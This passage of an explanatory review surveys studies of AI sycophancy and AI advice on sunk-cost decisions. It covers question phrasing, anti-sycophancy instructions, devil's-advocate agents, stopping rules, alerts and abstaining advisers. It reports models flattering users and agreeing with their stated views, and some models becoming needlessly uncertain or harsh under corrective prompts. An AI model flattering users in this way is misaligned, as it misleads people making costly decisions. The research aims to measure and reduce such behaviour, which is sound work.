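In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models are less sycophantic when users ask a question instead of stating a view. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying certainty. They sent all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to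 statements scored higher by about a quarter of the scale. Scores rose as the user sounded more certain. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering also reduced sycophancy, more than telling it not to be sycophantic did.

Part of this result comes from how it was measured, since a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The questions also had no clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the advice improved.

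*Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic benefit from phrasing problems as questions. It tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 300 romantic problems rewritten as statements, questions, conditionals and commands. The rewrites still conveyed the users' feelings and assumptions, which may explain why the result differs from the other experiment's. If so, "Should I keep my beloved café open?" will work little better than "I'm keeping my beloved café open". The result isn't conclusive, because the automated graders often disagreed with human ones about whether a reply had accepted the user's assumptions.

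The evidence for asking on behalf of a stranger is also mixed. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy only slightly, but the new wording still revealed the user's opinion. In *What Did They Mean?*, AI replies about problems at work or school often supported the user when the problem was described in the first person, and were more detached when it was described in the third person. The detached replies sometimes made excuses for the more powerful person. An employee who presents their own problem as a stranger's might therefore get less flattery but also less help in recognising a bad boss.

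Software could do the rewording. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) describes a method in which a model checks a prompt for wording that could bias its answer, identifies the type of bias and rewrites the prompt. On average, the method was more accurate than other prompting techniques. But if the model treated every mention of past costs as a bias, it could delete the builder's record too.

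Asking in a new conversation may also help, because a chat full of rescue plans could influence the model's next answer. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, Qwen3-Next was much less likely to change strategy when its record contained just two fruitless searches.

### Telling the adviser how to behave

A user or developer can give a chatbot a standing instruction, such as this made-up one: "Ignore money already spent unless it changes future costs or benefits. Compare the remaining cost, the expected earnings and what I would gain by stopping. Ask me for any figure that is missing." The request for missing figures matters because most people leave out at least one of the three. No published study appears to have tested such an instruction on advice to someone with a failing project. In Yee and Koh's experiment, models told to act as analytical investors showed almost no disposition effect, the tendency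 to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long, but they were making their own trades rather than advising anyone.

There is more evidence on instructions to be critical, but it is mixed. *ELEPHANT* tested the sentence "Please provide direct advice, even if critical, since it is more helpful to me" on 4,000 Reddit posts about conflicts, half of them by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Of the several remedies tested, this sentence worked best for six of the eight models, but none helped the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

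| Average for the six models | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared an author the forum blamed | 48% | 26% |
| Blamed an author the forum cleared | 23% | 46% |
| Agreed with the forum overall | 65% | 64% |

These averages, calculated from the figures in *ELEPHANT*, show that the models became harsher without becoming more accurate. If the same happened with advice on projects, the instruction would keep some people from wasting money on bad projects and lead about as many to abandon good ones. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may follow the instruction with better judgment.

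Other experiments also found drawbacks to reducing sycophancy. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), users stated a mistaken belief, and an instruction against sycophancy made the models somewhat less likely to adopt it. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without reasoning first, the instruction also turned about 21% of correct answers into expressions of uncertainty. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that training or prompting models to resist unsupported pressure often makes them worse at changing their answers when the user offers real evidence. A good adviser should reconsider its advice if the café owner reports that her rival has closed.

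Instructing the model to imagine that the user wanted the opposite is more promising. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added hints such as "It is probably not the case" to debate questions and measured how much the hints changed six models' answers. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some of them but made Llama 4 Scout worse. The researchers then gave the models ten worked examples in which the model considered how it would answer with the opposite hint and with no hint before giving a final answer.

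The new method nearly eliminated the effect of the hints in most of the models. When the hints sounded fairly confident, Llama had been about nine times as likely to say yes after a hint towards yes as after a hint towards no. The new method reduced that to about 1.2 times. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to answer against the hint, did so more strongly.

A model whose answer was always no would also be unaffected by hints, so the measure can't show that the answers were good. However, Bhalla and Gligorić report that the models still responded to genuine evidence. The café owner could run a simple version of this test by asking, "What would you advise if I had said I wanted to close, and what if I had said I wanted to open?" If the two answers differ but the facts don't, the chatbot was responding to her wishes.

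Instructions against sycophancy do sometimes work. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine fairly small open-weight models and found that asking for an independent judgment tended to reduce sycophancy, while asking for reassurance or expressing distress often increased it.

### Arguing the case against continuing

A devil's advocate's job is to argue against the group's preferred choice. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people often do this badly because they struggle to argue for something they don't believe. A language model can produce the arguments on request, and nobody has to risk their career by voicing them. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions under some conditions.

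In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and a "junior" who disagreed with them. After every eight messages, an AI system questioned the majority's view. This made the atmosphere more flexible and the participants more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send objections privately to the system, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

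This result is disappointing for failing projects, where people who know about the problems are often afraid to mention them. The experiment focused on how participants felt, so it doesn't show whether the groups made better decisions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior participants said an AI devil's advocate had a subtle effect on decisions, and one thought it wasn't worth the mental effort if the outcome stayed the same.

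AI advice that matches the user's way of thinking may do harm. *Beyond Black Boxes* found that highly educated managers became more overconfident and biased when they used AI, especially systems that matched their way of thinking. More experienced managers did not become overconfident, and their strategic reasoning improved.

The main weakness of a devil's advocate is that it can argue against any project, so the fact that it does so is no evidence that the project is failing. A user can get more from it by asking which figure would have to be wrong, and by how much, for stopping to be better. If the café owner expects to earn £25,000 and needs to spend another £15,000 to finish, stopping would be better only if her earnings fell more than 40% short of her forecast. She can then judge whether the arguments against opening make a shortfall that large likely.

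Better evidence may come from two planned studies. In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) propose comparing an AI that challenges managers with one that recommends a choice. The same team's *Shaping The Tool Or Shaping The Mind* (2026) would compare an AI that criticises a plan with one that offers alternatives and then tries to combine them. The team does not appear to have published results from either study.

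### Deciding in advance when to stop

People can also set a stopping rule before they spend the money, when nobody yet has a failure to defend. In an experiment published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people escalated less when missing a minimum target would lead to a change of policy. Automatic selling has similarly reduced the disposition effect in investment experiments.

A badly designed rule can make people stop too early. In experiments published in 1995, Chip Heath found that people keep mental budgets for projects and may stop when the budget runs out, even if finishing would pay. Suppose the café owner decides at the start never to spend more than £50,000. She has spent £40,000 and needs another £15,000 to finish the café, which will then earn £25,000. She would have to stop under this rule, because the limit includes the £40,000 she can't get back.

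Under a better rule, she would stop if the remaining cost exceeded the expected earnings. But she could get around it by raising her forecast. The rule would work better if it were tied to something she can't easily reinterpret, such as the number of customers her rival attracts in a given week. If that number passed a limit she had set in advance, she would have to get a new forecast from someone else before paying the builder again. This would force her to reconsider without automatically closing a good café.

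An AI system could monitor invoices and sales, then report to everyone involved when a project met the conditions for stopping. In the Pennsylvania trial, well-timed reminders got oncologists to hold difficult conversations more often, which suggests that such reports might prompt action. No published experiment appears to have tested AI-monitored stopping rules on failing projects.

Rules can also change behaviour in ways their designers didn't want. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined the intended and unintended consequences of an organisation's attempt to reduce irrational commitment. One risk is that a manager delays recording bad news because it would trigger a review. Taking the figures directly from the accounts would make this harder, though she could still postpone an invoice.

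### Alerts instead of recommendations

An alert is a notice that a decision needs attention, with no recommendation about what to do. For a failing project, it might read, "Sales have missed the plan for three months. Review whether to continue."

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared alerts with recommendations in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI system showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

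Recommendations and alerts were both better than no help. Recommendations improved the immediate move more than alerts did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over later moves. Alerts led to stronger play afterwards. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of recommendations from alerts alone, while weaker players got less from alerts.

The later mistakes matter for projects because someone who accepts advice to continue today will face the same choice again next month. But a chess player who follows a recommendation also reaches a position that she might not have chosen and may not understand. A manager who follows advice to close a project has no further decisions to make in it, so these mistakes may matter less when the advice is to stop.

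The recommendations were also highly accurate, so the experiment can't show how much damage bad ones would do. Following a wrong recommendation could end a healthy project, while a false alert might only waste an afternoon. But people learn to ignore alerts that are often false. They may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance, as Kockum's project controller did.

### Writing an answer first

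An adviser can require people to think through a decision before it shows them its advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) lists this approach, known as cognitive forcing, among the ways to stop people from accepting AI answers too readily.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI assistants with 21 people who adjusted an imaginary investment portfolio. One assistant recommended funds directly. The other asked people to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then inserted its feedback into their text. The second assistant fitted people's own reasoning better and led to slightly better decisions. The first took less effort and gave them more new ideas, and participants split evenly over which they preferred. With so few people, the difference in decisions is only suggestive.

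Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's advice could backfire for someone with a failing project. If the café owner writes "I should finish", she has one more decision to defend. She might do better to write down the remaining cost, the expected earnings and what she would gain by stopping, then decide after seeing the advice. If the chatbot questions a figure, she could change it without reversing a decision. This approach seems to be untested. Introzzi's participants relied on Gemini about equally whether or not they had made their own estimate first, so the order may matter less than people hope.

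### An adviser that sometimes abstains

An adviser can also stay silent when it has little to add. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how such silence affects people's response to the advice they do get in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing any advice. Half had an AI adviser that always gave a recommendation. The others learned that theirs would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it stayed silent on two of the first six decisions.

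In the last two decisions, both groups received the same kind of advice. Among people who rated their financial skills highly, 53.3% switched to the recommended option if the adviser had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the shares were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

An AI adviser that sometimes abstains could be useful because experienced people escalate their commitment more, according to Sleesman and colleagues' meta-analysis, and those who feel expert are often the hardest to advise. Wolczynski and colleagues' results suggest that abstaining helped these people because they had less advice to evaluate.

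But the adviser that always spoke also gave some pointless advice, and experts may have stopped listening for that reason. On the two decisions where the other adviser stayed silent, this one recommended one of two equally good options, even if the person had already chosen the other.

The silences were also random, although participants had been told that they reflected the adviser's judgment. So people who felt expert became more receptive even though the advice was no better, and a bad adviser might gain influence in the same way. An adviser for failing projects should at least explain its silences. The café owner could take "No advice available" to mean that nothing is wrong, but from "I can't judge this without a sales forecast" she would know what to find out.

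### How much influence an adviser should have

Direct recommendations usually change decisions most, whether they are right or wrong. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot could move investors towards the better fund or the worse one. Questions and open discussion leave more of the judgment to the user, but they may change little. The questions in the hotel experiment did not reduce choices of the worse room, and in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, talking to a language model did not change people's donations.

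Whether recommendations or questions help more depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose a recommendation changes 40 out of 100 people's decisions, for the better when it is right and for the worse when it is wrong, while questions change only 10, always for the better. If the recommendations are right 70% of the time, 28 people gain and 12 lose, a net gain of 16. If they are right 60% of the time, the net gain is 8, less than the 10 from questions. The two are equal at 62.5%, assuming that all mistakes are equally harmful.

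A chatbot with reliable figures for all three terms of the forward-looking comparison should easily pass that mark, so it should usually give a recommendation. When it has only a hopeful owner's summary, nobody knows how often it will be right, so it would do better to ask her for the missing figures than to recommend anything or ask how she feels about the project.

Developers can also combine continuous information with recommendations. Reicherts and colleagues describe an earlier study of pilots choosing where to divert a flight. Pilots more readily accepted an AI system that continuously pointed out problems at nearby airports than one that recommended an airport, and they over-relied on it less. They decided faster when they had both. An adviser to the café owner could likewise show the remaining cost and the latest sales forecast throughout the project, and add a recommendation when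 a payment to the builder is due.
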